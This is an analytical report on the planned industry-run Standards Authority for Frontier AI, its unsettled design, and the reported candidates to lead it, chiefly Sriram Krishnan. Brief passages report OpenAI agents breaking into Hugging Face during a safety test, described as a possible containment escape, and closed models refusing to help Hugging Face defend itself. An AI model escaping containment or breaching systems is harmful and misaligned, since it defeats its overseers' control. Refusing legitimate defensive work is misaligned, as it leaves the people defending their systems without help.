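# The search for a leader of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the approaches to Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar

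## The planned standards body and why it needs a leader

In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned a body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), to set safety and security standards for companies that build the most advanced AI models. The three would set it up on their own, without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, people familiar with the matter told The Information for its 24 September report, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. At the time of the report, SAFA had no head. A working group from the three companies was discussing candidates, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, and Arati Prabhakar, who had been President Biden's science adviser.

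A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time, so someone has to keep updating which models count as others improve. A self-regulatory organisation is a body that an industry runs and funds to set and enforce rules for its own members, sometimes under a government agency. Everyone involved has in mind the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, say that the industry funds FINRA and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

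FINRA is not part of the government, but its rules bind brokers because the SEC, a federal agency with powers from Congress, stands behind them. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) calls the SEC the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. This is slightly too strong, since the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a similar body for the futures industry. But Congress has given no agency that kind of authority over AI developers.

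The US government already has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

### From an essay in July to a plan in September

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, brought the idea to wide attention with an essay on 14 July 2026. A contributor to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, had already proposed a federally supervised organisation modelled on FINRA in April. In June, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a framework for federal AI governance, and Google's adopted the FINRA structure under the name "FARO".

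In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that the United States establish a standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry. The body would choose benchmarks and set thresholds on them. Any model above the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether it was openly released. Models below them, for example from startups or universities, would be exempt. Developers would at first share frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the American market. The body would eventually develop its own tests that developers had never seen, so that nobody could train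 a model to pass them. If the situation became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown in development among the companies.

In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted the body to start work before the end of the year and described a board with an independent majority.

The heads of the other two companies had asked for different things. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the three positions that week. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a government agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block model releases from its first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred an international forum, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies and use access to markets and models as leverage. So Google was the first to favor the FINRA model,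 and by joining the SAFA plan Anthropic is helping to build something much weaker than its chief executive called for in July.

Reactions to the essay were mostly favorable. Kahn reports that Altman called it "thoughtful", Elon Musk thought it a good starting point, and even David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, who usually opposes tech regulation, saw merit in it. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio was less enthusiastic. He understood the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary scheme, but said that there had to be a clear roadmap to a mandatory one and that independent auditors should check whether companies met the standards.

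The White House had wavered for months. In May, Musk, Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, persuaded it to shelve an executive order that would have created some oversight of powerful new models, Semafor reported. But on 2 June the president issued Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for government review of advanced models before release. Mintz's *AI* (2026), the law firm's Washington report for July, summarises the order. Later that month the administration took a much harsher approach, imposing export controls that led Anthropic to disable two of its models temporarily and asking OpenAI for significant changes before a release. Both companies objected that the measures were excessive.

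Those complaints are the background to Bloomberg's report of 17 July, which the insurance trade publication Claims Journal reprinted as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. Bloomberg's sources could not say what tests the regulator would run, who would fund it or exactly what the SEC would do.

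By August a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation was circulating within the administration. Two people who had seen a draft described it to The Information, which reported on 27 August that the order had stalled (*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*).

The draft order stalled, but it is less clear why. The fullest public retelling of The Information's September report, 李's Chinese-language *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. An English summary of the same report, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), reports only that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. Zuckerberg also objected in private, telephoning Trump about the proposed regulator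 in the week of 17 August, according to a Politico story relayed in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). The accounts are compatible and the timing is suggestive, but no one has shown that either man's objection stopped the order. The dispute had also narrowed by early September, when, according to Constantin, the White House was choosing between a FINRA-style body funded by the firms it regulated and a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's.

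According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in any further. The companies had sought a body with federal backing, and they turned to SAFA when that backing did not come.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body derived from Hassabis's proposal. AFP's story on the confirmation, published in The Straits Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), also covers earlier hostility to the plan. Two days before the confirmation, Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, had accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but disputed who should write them and whose interests they should protect. Trump had dismissed warnings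 about AI risk as "hoaxes".

The Information's report on SAFA followed on 24 September. On 29 September the White House presented a rival of sorts, an industry pledge on AI. Zuckerberg had begun thinking about the pledge during a state dinner the week before, a source told Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, he drafted the text himself, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign. SAFA's leader will therefore deal with a White House that already has its own industry agreement, which came from one of the regulator's best-known opponents.

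### What SAFA would do, and what nobody has settled

The planned tasks are fairly specific. In the accounts of 李 and of a second Chinese outlet, 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), SAFA would:

- support safety testing by third parties before a company deploys a model;
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- turn the voluntary safety commitments that the laboratories have already made into concrete standards of practice;
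- set the qualifications for independent auditors of models and laboratories.

It would also write the standards and benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation. A small change in a benchmark can determine whether the three founders regulate only themselves or also a competitor that had no hand in writing the rules. The working group did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open-source models, though they could come under the standards later if their models crossed the threshold. Some people in the industry share a milder form of Gomez's complaint. They worry, 李 reports, that SAFA could become a barrier to entry that shuts competitors, especially open-source developers, out of the writing of standards.

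Several other important questions were open when the plan surfaced. Stan notes that SAFA's powers to act against a company that broke its standards had not been set out. A third Chinese-language account, 信報財經新聞's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, describes the standards as voluntary. This weakens the comparison with FINRA. The companies have copied FINRA's structure, an industry body with rules and auditors, but have had to leave out the SEC, which makes FINRA's rules enforceable. A body without a statute behind it can still bind its members by contract or embarrass them by publishing its findings, but it is unknown whether SAFA would do either. Membership was also undecided.

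The working group had not agreed on whether SAFA should test models itself or leave testing to others. That decision was tied to the question of what to do about CAISI, which already does some testing. Some members thought CAISI might not have the resources for the increasingly complex tests that frontier models need, and wanted to add tests and evaluations to those CAISI runs. It was still unclear how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work and whether they would duplicate it.

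CAISI was not in a strong position to negotiate. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months in the post, and the head of its parent institute became acting director. Kahn reports that the administration had earlier replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. Past work at one of the three companies might also count against a candidate for SAFA.

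### How it differs from the Frontier Model Forum

The companies already have an industry body for frontier safety, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. According to the joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, it would advance safety research, develop technical evaluations and support best practices and standards across the industry. The Forum soon had an executive director, Chris Meserole, and a fund of more than $10 million for safety research, both introduced in its *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*.

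The Forum and SAFA overlap on paper, but they differ in how they would treat a company that doesn't want to cooperate. The Forum's members pool research and expertise. SAFA, as the working group imagines it, would decide which models are covered, what their developers must report and who is qualified to audit them, and it might run its own tests. Those are a regulator's functions, even if SAFA has no legal force. Microsoft, a founder of the Forum, is not among the three companies behind the new plan.

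According to 李, a person who had taken part in the Forum's work doubted that new organisations of this kind really solve the problem of governing AI, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another institution. The Forum's existence lends that view some support. If three of its four founders now think they need a second body, either the Forum was never meant to do this job or it did not do it well enough.

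### Why the first leader matters

The first head of SAFA would start without a rulebook, a federal supervisor or mandatory industry membership, all of which a new head of FINRA inherits. This would make incident reporting difficult, for example. Shortly before the plan became public, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a widely used repository of open-source code and models, during a safety test. If something similar happened at one of SAFA's founding companies in its first month, the chief executive would have no settled rule to apply and no penalty to enforce it. He or she would have to decide whether a mishap in a test counts as an incident, how soon the company must report it and whether anyone outside can read the report, and then persuade the company to comply. The handling of the first such case would probably shape the next several, since there would be little else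 to go by.

Much the same is true of the threshold for frontier models, the division of work with CAISI, and the choice between running tests and certifying others to run them. The leader would also be largely responsible for persuading a reluctant administration to add legal force later, which Hassabis thought "could quickly follow" once the tests had proved useful.

The choice of leader would matter much less if the companies settled all of this in a charter before anyone took the job. But in September the working group was discussing the posts of chief executive, chair and scientific adviser at the same time as the body's functions. A candidate whom all three companies want therefore has some bargaining power, most of it before accepting. He or she could ask for a fixed term, a guaranteed budget or a right to publish findings as a condition of taking the job. After the appointment, the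 leader would have to make the same requests to the companies that SAFA is supposed to judge.

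## What was reported about the search, and how certain it is

A candidate can bargain with the three companies only after being offered a job, and it is hard to establish whether anyone has received an offer. Nearly everything public about SAFA's search comes from the 24 September article in The Information by Leo Schwartz and Stephanie Palazzolo, who relied on unnamed sources. Other readers learned the names from retellings, where it is easy to miss the difference between discussing a person and offering that person a job.

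### Considered, contacted, approached, appointed

The working group considers someone when a member puts their name forward and the others discuss it, possibly without that person's knowledge. It contacts someone when a member speaks to them about a role at SAFA, perhaps without saying which one. It approaches someone when a member sounds them out about a particular post, such as chief executive. The companies appoint someone when they give that person the post.

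If the group has only discussed Prabhakar, that is evidence about the group's preferences but not about hers. She might be keen, think the whole idea a mistake, or have learned of it from the press. A list of considered names can also include long shots, because discussing someone commits the group to nothing. An approach is a bigger step, since the candidate might say yes, or might say no and tell people about it. A candidate who has been approached can also start to bargain, and the companies' answers would reveal a good deal about what kind of body they want.

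People can also drop out at any point. Someone who declined after one phone call may still be on the list an outsider hears about two weeks later.

### What the accounts say about each name

李 gives the fullest public list, which includes Krishnan, Prabhakar, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and the entrepreneur and venture capitalist David Friedberg. For scientific adviser, 李 names Beth Barnes, who founded and runs the AI research nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The first list ends with a Chinese word meaning "and others", so there may well be more candidates than these six.

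李 links only Barnes and Christiano to a particular post, and lists the other four people alongside three posts (chief executive, chair and scientific adviser) without saying who was considered for which. The next sentence deals with the scientific adviser separately, so the group most likely had those four in mind for chief executive or chair. But this is an inference from the order of two sentences, and it is weakest for Prabhakar, who has been a president's science adviser and could also advise SAFA on science.

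Stan, by contrast, gives the role but not the names, writing that members of the group have considered "several well-known figures for the chief executive role". Combining the two accounts suggests that the group considered Krishnan for chief executive, which is plausible, but neither writer reported it. The same inference would make Rice a candidate for chief executive, when a former secretary of state might just as easily have been considered for chair.

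We can check part of 李's list without relying on a translation, because The Information tags its articles by subject. The tags on this article include Krishnan, Prabhakar, Rice and Christiano, so we can be confident that the original covers those four. Friedberg and Barnes are not tagged, but neither are Zuckerberg and Huang, though 李's retelling of the article describes their opposition to a regulator. A missing tag is therefore poor evidence that the article left someone out. The tags also don't show whether the group had offered a person the job or only mentioned the name once.

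In some descriptions of the report, the companies approached Krishnan to be chief executive and contacted Prabhakar about a role, which would put his candidacy a stage ahead of hers. Both claims could be true, but 李 writes only that the group was "discussing" candidates, and Stan only that members had "considered" them. This evidence supports only the claim that the group discussed both people.

Translation makes the verbs even harder to interpret. 李 writes that some candidates had not yet been formally approached, using the Chinese verb 接洽, which can mean anything from contacting someone to opening talks about an arrangement. Anyone translating it back into English has to choose between "contacted" and "approached", and may unknowingly overstate or understate how far talks with a candidate had progressed.

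### How far to trust the list

The sources cautioned that nobody had yet formally approached some of the people on the list, and that it was unclear whether the group was still actively considering everyone on it. 李 prints both caveats in bold.

The caveat that some candidates had not been formally approached leaves open how many had been. If the list is just the six names and "some" means at least two, then at most four people had been formally approached, and possibly nobody. In ordinary speech "some had not" suggests that others had, and a careful reporter who knew of one or two approaches might write exactly that, but the wording doesn't establish it. Krishnan could have been the only candidate formally approached, or one of those who had not been. Even candidates who had not been formally approached could have had an informal conversation, which would still count as contact.

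The doubt about who was still in the running could have arisen because a candidate had said no, the group had become less interested in someone, or the sources' information was a week or two old. Members of the working group would presumably know who was left, unless they had not decided themselves. So either some of the people who spoke to Schwartz and Palazzolo were slightly outside the group, or the list was still quite unsettled. Both possibilities are reasons not to read the list as a shortlist, though the names could still be right.

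The Information has a good record on this story and evidently had sources who knew what was going on. In mid-September, its *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* also cited people familiar with the matter, who said the three companies had been talking even before Amodei publicly called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) covered the talks on 14 September, and OpenAI confirmed the plan a day later.

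Still, the confirmation is stronger evidence for the plan than for the names. Many people at three large companies can know that a plan exists, but far fewer will know who is on a list of candidates, and such a list can change after a single meeting. OpenAI's statement, which The Straits Times carried, also came nine days before the names were reported, so it cannot confirm them.

The six names appear in five places, but all five rely on reporting by The Information, so the repetition does not make the report more certain. Stan notes that The Next Web had not independently verified the report, and 李 credits The Information throughout.

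Unnamed sources can have their own reasons for talking. Someone at one of the companies might want to show that SAFA appeals to both parties, or to see how Washington reacts to a name before approaching the person. There is no sign that this happened, but "considered" could describe either a clear favorite or someone whose name was floated only to test the reaction.

It is also unclear who would make the final decision. Three days after the report, the headline of IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) raised the question of who chooses the watchdogs. The working group is looking for SAFA's leader, but 李 does not name its members or say whether they can appoint someone themselves or only recommend a candidate to the companies' chief executives. If they can only recommend, an approach from the group would carry less weight, since Hassabis, Altman or Amodei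 might still object.

Neither the companies nor any of the six people seem to have commented publicly on the names. This silence is hard to interpret, because someone in serious talks would keep quiet, but someone who was never contacted might too. Someone as well known as Rice could easily have issued a denial, so the apparent lack of one counts slightly in favor of the list, though it does not show what stage anyone had reached.

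### The search since September

As of 5 December 2026, there is no known appointment, refusal by any of the six, or launch of SAFA. The lack of news does not show that the search has stopped, because coverage seems to thin out after Stan's article of 28 September and companies rarely announce that they are still looking for someone. A private refusal in October could easily have gone unreported.

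The companies have not missed their own target for the launch, and they can launch without a leader if necessary. The Frontier Model Forum is a precedent, since its founders announced it in July 2023 and did not name its executive director until October. A lack of news in December is therefore roughly what one would expect whether the plan is on track or has quietly failed. If there were still no news by the spring of 2027, it would be much harder to believe that the plan was on track.

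Several government bodies have appeared in the meantime, and news about them is easily mistaken for news about SAFA. In early October Trump chose four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Stan reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Like SAFA, the force has no statutory authority, but it is part of the government, and none of the four officials is among the six people 李 names. Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That board would also be separate from SAFA.

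Trump told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and by November CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, was apparently operating as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its staff had begun reporting informally to an office of the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This matters to anyone considering the top job at SAFA, because the leader would have to agree with CAISSI on who tests what. In September that looked like a negotiation with a short-staffed technical agency, but by November the White House might have had a say as well.

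The industry pledge of 29 September may have changed the job more. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The Straits Times reported that the pledge's voluntary standards include independent audits. One of SAFA's planned tasks is to set auditors' qualifications, so the pledge could have made the post more attractive. But it could also have had the opposite effect, because a company that wants to avoid SAFA can now point to a promise it made to the president. Any candidate who was hesitating on 24 September had a good reason to wait once the pledge was made, but it is unknown whether any did.

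The table places each person at the furthest stage that the public evidence supports.

| Name | Post | Stage reached | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sriram Krishnan | Chief executive or chair (inferred) | Considered | Fairly strong: 李 names him and The Information tags him. The claim of an approach is unconfirmed. |
| Arati Prabhakar | Chief executive or chair (inferred), possibly scientific adviser | Considered | Fairly strong: 李 names her and The Information tags her. The claim of contact is unconfirmed. |
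| Condoleezza Rice | Chief executive or chair (inferred) | Considered | Fairly strong: 李 names her and The Information tags her. |
| David Friedberg | Chief executive or chair (inferred) | Considered | Moderate: 李 names him, but there is no tag. |
| Beth Barnes | Scientific adviser | Considered | Moderate: 李 gives her name and the post, but there is no tag. |
| Paul Christiano | Scientific adviser | Considered | Fairly strong: 李 gives his name and the post, and The Information tags him. |

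## Sriram Krishnan's record and the case for and against him

Much more is public about Krishnan's career than about his candidacy. He spent most of his career building products at large technology companies and investing in smaller ones, then spent about a year and a half in the White House helping to write AI policy for a president who wanted very little regulation. Critics of his candidacy to lead SAFA can cite his comments about regulators and, since October, a venture fund.

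### From Microsoft to the White House

Krishnan moved from India to the United States in 2007 to work for Microsoft and spent just over six years there, mostly working on its cloud computing service, Azure. According to Axios' *What to know about Sriram Krishnan, whose AI appointment sparked MAGA outrage*, he then held senior product roles at Snap, Facebook, Yahoo and Twitter, and became a US citizen in 2016. His Milken Institute speaker biography, *Sriram Krishnan*, mentions his work on Facebook's Audience Network, which places advertisements in other companies' apps, and on Twitter's home timeline. None of these jobs seems to have involved setting standards or auditing.

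He next became a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in late 2020 according to Axios and in 2021 according to the Milken Institute. He invested in consumer and social media startups. When Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022, the firm put in $400 million. Krishnan worked on that investment and then helped Musk reorganise the company, according to 金融界's *特朗普前AI顾问斯里拉姆・克里希南拟募集5亿美元AI风投基金* (2026). David Sacks, who also helped Musk at Twitter, later recruited Krishnan to the White House. Krishnan moved to Andreessen Horowitz's crypto team and opened the firm's London office in 2023, then announced in November 2024 that he was leaving.

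Trump named Krishnan senior policy adviser on AI on 22 December 2024. Far-right commentators, including Laura Loomer and Matt Gaetz, attacked the choice because Krishnan had argued for letting more skilled immigrants settle in the United States, and some of the abuse was openly racist. Musk and Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, defended him. Because the quarrel was about immigration, it is weak evidence of how either party would receive him as a regulator of AI.

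He started work in January 2025. On the legal podcast Law, disrupted, he recalled entering the White House on a guest pass, a few hours before he was sworn in, to brief officials on a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They wanted to know how a Chinese laboratory had done so well, apparently so cheaply. He and Sacks believed that the Biden administration had worried too much about existential risk and had kept American technology from allies who wanted to buy it. Their priority was to stay ahead of China.

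### What he did in government

Krishnan's best-known work is the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. 金融界 reports that he led the drafting, while the Milken Institute calls him "a key architect". The plan favored federal legislation over state AI rules and proposed faster permits for data centers. At a Politico conference that September, Krishnan described three aims: building the data centers and power supply that AI needs, giving American companies the resources to make the leading models, and getting the rest of the world to use American rather than Chinese AI.

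He maintains that the plan also took risks seriously, and told the podcast that officials had often discussed them in private. But his remedy was more technology and innovation, with as little red tape as possible. This position is coherent and may be right for some risks, such as software flaws that a better model can find and fix. It is less helpful to a standards body, which has to decide what a company must do before the better technology arrives.

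He also supported the December 2025 executive order that directed the federal government to challenge state AI laws. He attended the signing in the Oval Office and said afterwards that the order would protect companies from "onerous state laws". On the podcast he said that startups cannot be expected to comply with fifty sets of rules, and that without a national law California and New York would in practice write the rules for everyone. The administration's framework would keep protections for creators, children and communities near data centers, and against censorship. None of these protections concerns testing frontier models for dangerous abilities.

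The case against a patchwork of state laws is respectable, and many people who want strict federal rules accept it, but Krishnan's examples are weaker. He said that California's SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made open-source models illegal in practice because chief executives would have been criminally liable for whatever happened. The final bill relied on civil penalties and did not ban open models, though its critics had some reason to think that it would discourage companies from releasing them. He also said that the government had approved no nuclear reactors for more than thirty years before this administration, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012. He was speaking on a podcast, where people often exaggerate, to a friendly host whose law firm represents Andreessen Horowitz. But both errors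 overstate the burden of regulation, and SAFA's head would have to describe that burden accurately to companies that have every reason to overstate it too.

Krishnan's most relevant experience for SAFA is a May 2026 agreement in which Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. Officials would have 30 days before a release to assess a model's capabilities and security risks. Krishnan helped broker the agreement, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, though how much he contributed is unclear. The arrangement looks a lot like the voluntary first stage of Hassabis's proposal. SAFA would presumably like to recruit Microsoft and xAI, so if Krishnan did persuade them to accept testing before release, he has already done part of the job.

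Krishnan announced on 6 June that he would leave at the end of the month. He gave no reason, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026). 金融界 connects his exit to the trouble the administration's light-touch policy ran into in April, when Anthropic's Mythos model proved so good at hacking that senior officials such as Bessent stepped in. That is plausible, but Krishnan has not said so.

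### "There will not be an FDA for AI"

"There will not be an FDA for AI," Krishnan told the Financial Times days after leaving, referring to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve medicines before anyone can sell them. He argued that a central agency would slow progress by making every company hire lawyers before it could release a model, and said this was "never, never going to happen under President Trump". PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’* quotes the interview at some length.

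The timing was awkward because critics had seen the government's June measures against Anthropic and OpenAI as de facto licensing. Krishnan answered on the podcast that "two things can be true": the government should not make companies apply for permission, and it should not stand by when a model threatens power plants or banks. He described the aim as letting the people who protect critical systems see a dangerous model a few days before attackers do.

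In the newspaper interview where he made the "FDA" remark, he also suggested that the industry itself should do more of the oversight of the most powerful systems. Under a voluntary framework, AI companies, chipmakers and cybersecurity experts would work with government agencies to find security risks before a release. *Trump rejects 'FDA for AI'* (2026), a summary on the site ChinaTechNews, includes this part of the interview. He said this eleven days before Hassabis published his essay.

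On 28 July, when the podcast's host asked about the essay, Krishnan called it "a wonderful proposal". He compared the body that Hassabis wanted to the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), the film studios' trade group, which rates films so that the government does not have to. He said the industry is in the best position to keep itself safe because it has the talent, computing power and technical skill. He was suspicious of international regulators, but wanted model developers in allied countries to take part.

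So Krishnan had endorsed something like SAFA about two months before his name came up in connection with it. But his comparison to film ratings changes the proposal considerably. Hassabis wanted federal oversight and, eventually, compulsory tests, whereas film ratings are voluntary, though many cinemas refuse to show unrated films. Krishnan praised the industry's part of the plan but did not mention the federal supervisor or the compulsory tests, and compulsory tests are hard to reconcile with what he had told the Financial Times. SAFA, as the three companies now plan it, has no federal supervisor or compulsory tests, so it is closer to what Krishnan described than to what Hassabis wrote.

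### His critics and his defenders

The most detailed case against Krishnan is his profile in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against corporate influence in government. The title makes the group's opinion clear, but the profile's account of his career largely agrees with friendlier ones, so its bias lies mostly in which facts it selects. For example, it dwells on political donations by the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who each gave $2.5 million to a committee supporting Trump and $12.5 million to one supporting the crypto industry. These were his bosses' donations, and they reveal little about him.

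Other items in the profile matter more for SAFA. Krishnan was part of the American delegation to the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which included nobody from the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. It is not known whether he had any say in that. At the Indian summit a year later, he himself told the European Union to be "less focused on governance and less focused on doomerism". He also likes to quote Sacks's advice that the government should let Silicon Valley "cook". Given this record, an independent auditor might well doubt that SAFA under Krishnan would back a finding that embarrassed a member.

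Krishnan has more defenders than critics, but most of the defenders had reasons to be kind. Sacks, who hired him, praised his work on "policy initiatives and international diplomacy" when Krishnan left, and a White House spokesman called him "a critical asset". A person who was considering investing in Krishnan's fund told The Information that his experience as an operator, investor and policymaker would be valuable to companies.

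Praise from the Center for AI Policy is more interesting, because the group campaigned for rules that Krishnan opposes. It existed to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, and it went on to propose a law with testing requirements for advanced systems and to call for mandatory national security audits. Yet in its *CAIP Statement on Michael Kratsios and Sriram Krishnan* (2024), published the day after Krishnan's appointment, the group's director called him a "knowledgeable and accomplished technologist" and looked forward to working with him. Groups in Washington say such things about most new officials, and Krishnan had not yet done anything in the job. The statement suggests that people on the safety side thought him approachable then, but it isn't evidence that they still did after eighteen months of his policies.

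### Would he bind the companies?

One argument against Krishnan runs as follows:

1. The head of a standards body must be willing to bind its members.
2. Krishnan opposed a federal regulator for AI.
3. So Krishnan is unsuited to head SAFA.

The requirement that the head be willing to bind members seems reasonable, as long as "bind" is understood in a way that fits SAFA. The founders have not set out its enforcement powers, but its head would at least have to hold companies to what they had signed, tell them when they fail a test, and perhaps tell the public.

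The claim that Krishnan opposed a federal regulator is nearly right. On the podcast he summarised the president's June order as ruling out both a regulatory body and a licensing regime, but all his examples of what he fears, such as drug approvals and nuclear licenses, involve permission before release.

Even if both claims are true, the conclusion follows only if anyone who opposes a government regulator will also be unwilling to bind companies through a private one. That is false as a general rule. People often set up private regulation because they dislike the public kind, and they then have a reason to make it work, since a scandal would bring the government in. Krishnan described the MPAA this way, saying that the studios wrote their own rules because nobody wanted officials to watch every film and count the swear words.

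The reply rescues him from the charge of inconsistency, but it relies on the companies' fear of something worse. Hollywood's scheme had force because censorship by the authorities was a real possibility. Krishnan has told the AI industry, in the plainest words he could find, that it has nothing of the kind to fear while Trump is president. A member of SAFA that wanted to ignore an unwelcome finding before January 2029 could quote its own chief executive on why the government would do nothing about it. (Congress might act, or the White House might change its mind, as it did in June. Neither would be Krishnan's doing.)

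A better objection, which does not depend on a premise about federal regulators, is that no public account of Krishnan's record shows him making a company do something it did not want to do. The early-access agreement was voluntary. The government did use force in June, but his part in that has not been reported. When the podcast's host asked whether the government might block a release, he dismissed the issue as "theoretical and moot" because, in his experience, the laboratories and the government had the same goals and worked together well. But Anthropic and OpenAI had objected to the government's measures only weeks earlier.

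These companies and a regulator may both want to prevent a disaster and still disagree about whether a given model is safe enough to release when a competitor is about to launch its own. A standards body needs a head mainly to handle cases like this, and Krishnan has said almost nothing about how he would do so.

He would probably also define SAFA's task narrowly. He has spoken of a very small set of models with advanced abilities in cybersecurity or biology, while Hassabis also wanted tests for signs of deception. Krishnan's comments on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also suggest a narrow focus. He acknowledged that this might be one of the first cases of a model escaping containment, which people had discussed for years. But he was most struck that leading closed models had refused to help Hugging Face defend itself, because the work looked like hacking, and that a Chinese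 open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run) had helped instead. His emphasis is understandable, since the host had been asking about open models, but after such an incident SAFA's head would have to ask what the developer did wrong.

His enthusiasm for open-weight models could also be an asset, because some critics of SAFA fear that it will shut out open-source developers. Krishnan wants American open-weight models to win, and he could say so to the founders with more authority than most candidates. On this question he is arguably less captured by the three companies than a typical safety researcher who has worked for one of them.

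Krishnan's views on government licensing do not disqualify him, but they leave him with more to prove than someone who has stopped a company from doing something profitable. He could supply some of that proof before taking the job by asking the companies for the right to publish failed tests.

### The $500 million fund

In October 2026, about two weeks after Krishnan's name appeared in connection with SAFA, The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund* cited three people who said he was raising money to invest in growth- and later-stage AI companies. A Chinese text from 金融界, which appears to be a translation of that report, gives more detail. Krishnan would be the only general partner, the person who runs the fund and chooses its investments. The fund would back American companies, particularly in national security and cybersecurity, and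 look for businesses that could work closely with the government, as aerospace companies do with NASA. Possible investors included university endowments. One source expected the fund to start investing by the end of the year.

This gives his opponents a second argument:

1. The head of a standards body must have no stake in the firms that it judges.
2. Krishnan is raising a fund to invest in AI companies.
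3. So Krishnan has a conflict of interest.

Investing in AI companies would not necessarily give Krishnan a stake in a firm that SAFA judges. SAFA would at first judge a handful of frontier developers, and most companies that use AI will never be among them. Whether he would have such a stake depends on what the fund buys, and nobody has named a company that he intends to back.

The fund might buy shares in one of the founders. OpenAI and Anthropic are well past their early stages, and investors expected Anthropic to go public around November. A $500 million fund would be a minor participant in either company's financing. It might instead back a rival developer, such as Thinking Machines or Reflection, which Krishnan named on the podcast among the American companies whose open-weight models he hoped would catch up with the Chinese ones. There is no sign that he plans to invest in them, but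 if he did, he would have a financial interest in the threshold that decides which models SAFA evaluates.

Given its stated focus, the fund is most likely to buy into cybersecurity companies, most of which SAFA would not judge. These investments could still create a conflict of interest, because SAFA is to set the qualifications for independent auditors, and a security company in the fund might want to become one. SAFA's head might also learn what unreleased models can do. By Krishnan's account, Anthropic told the government about Mythos a week or two before announcing it, and an investor in security companies who had that kind of notice could profit without owning a share in any laboratory. The demand that the head have no stake in the firms SAFA judges is therefore too weak. It should cover any company whose value depends on SAFA's decisions or on what SAFA's staff know.

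Venture fund managers commonly take a fifth of the profits, so if a $500 million fund doubled its investors' money, its managers would earn about $100 million. The terms of Krishnan's fund are not public, but he would have no other general partner to share with. The prospective investor who spoke to The Information also thought his background would be especially valuable to companies facing complicated regulation. If he ran SAFA, he would help shape that regulation, so his usefulness to those companies would become the main problem with the fund.

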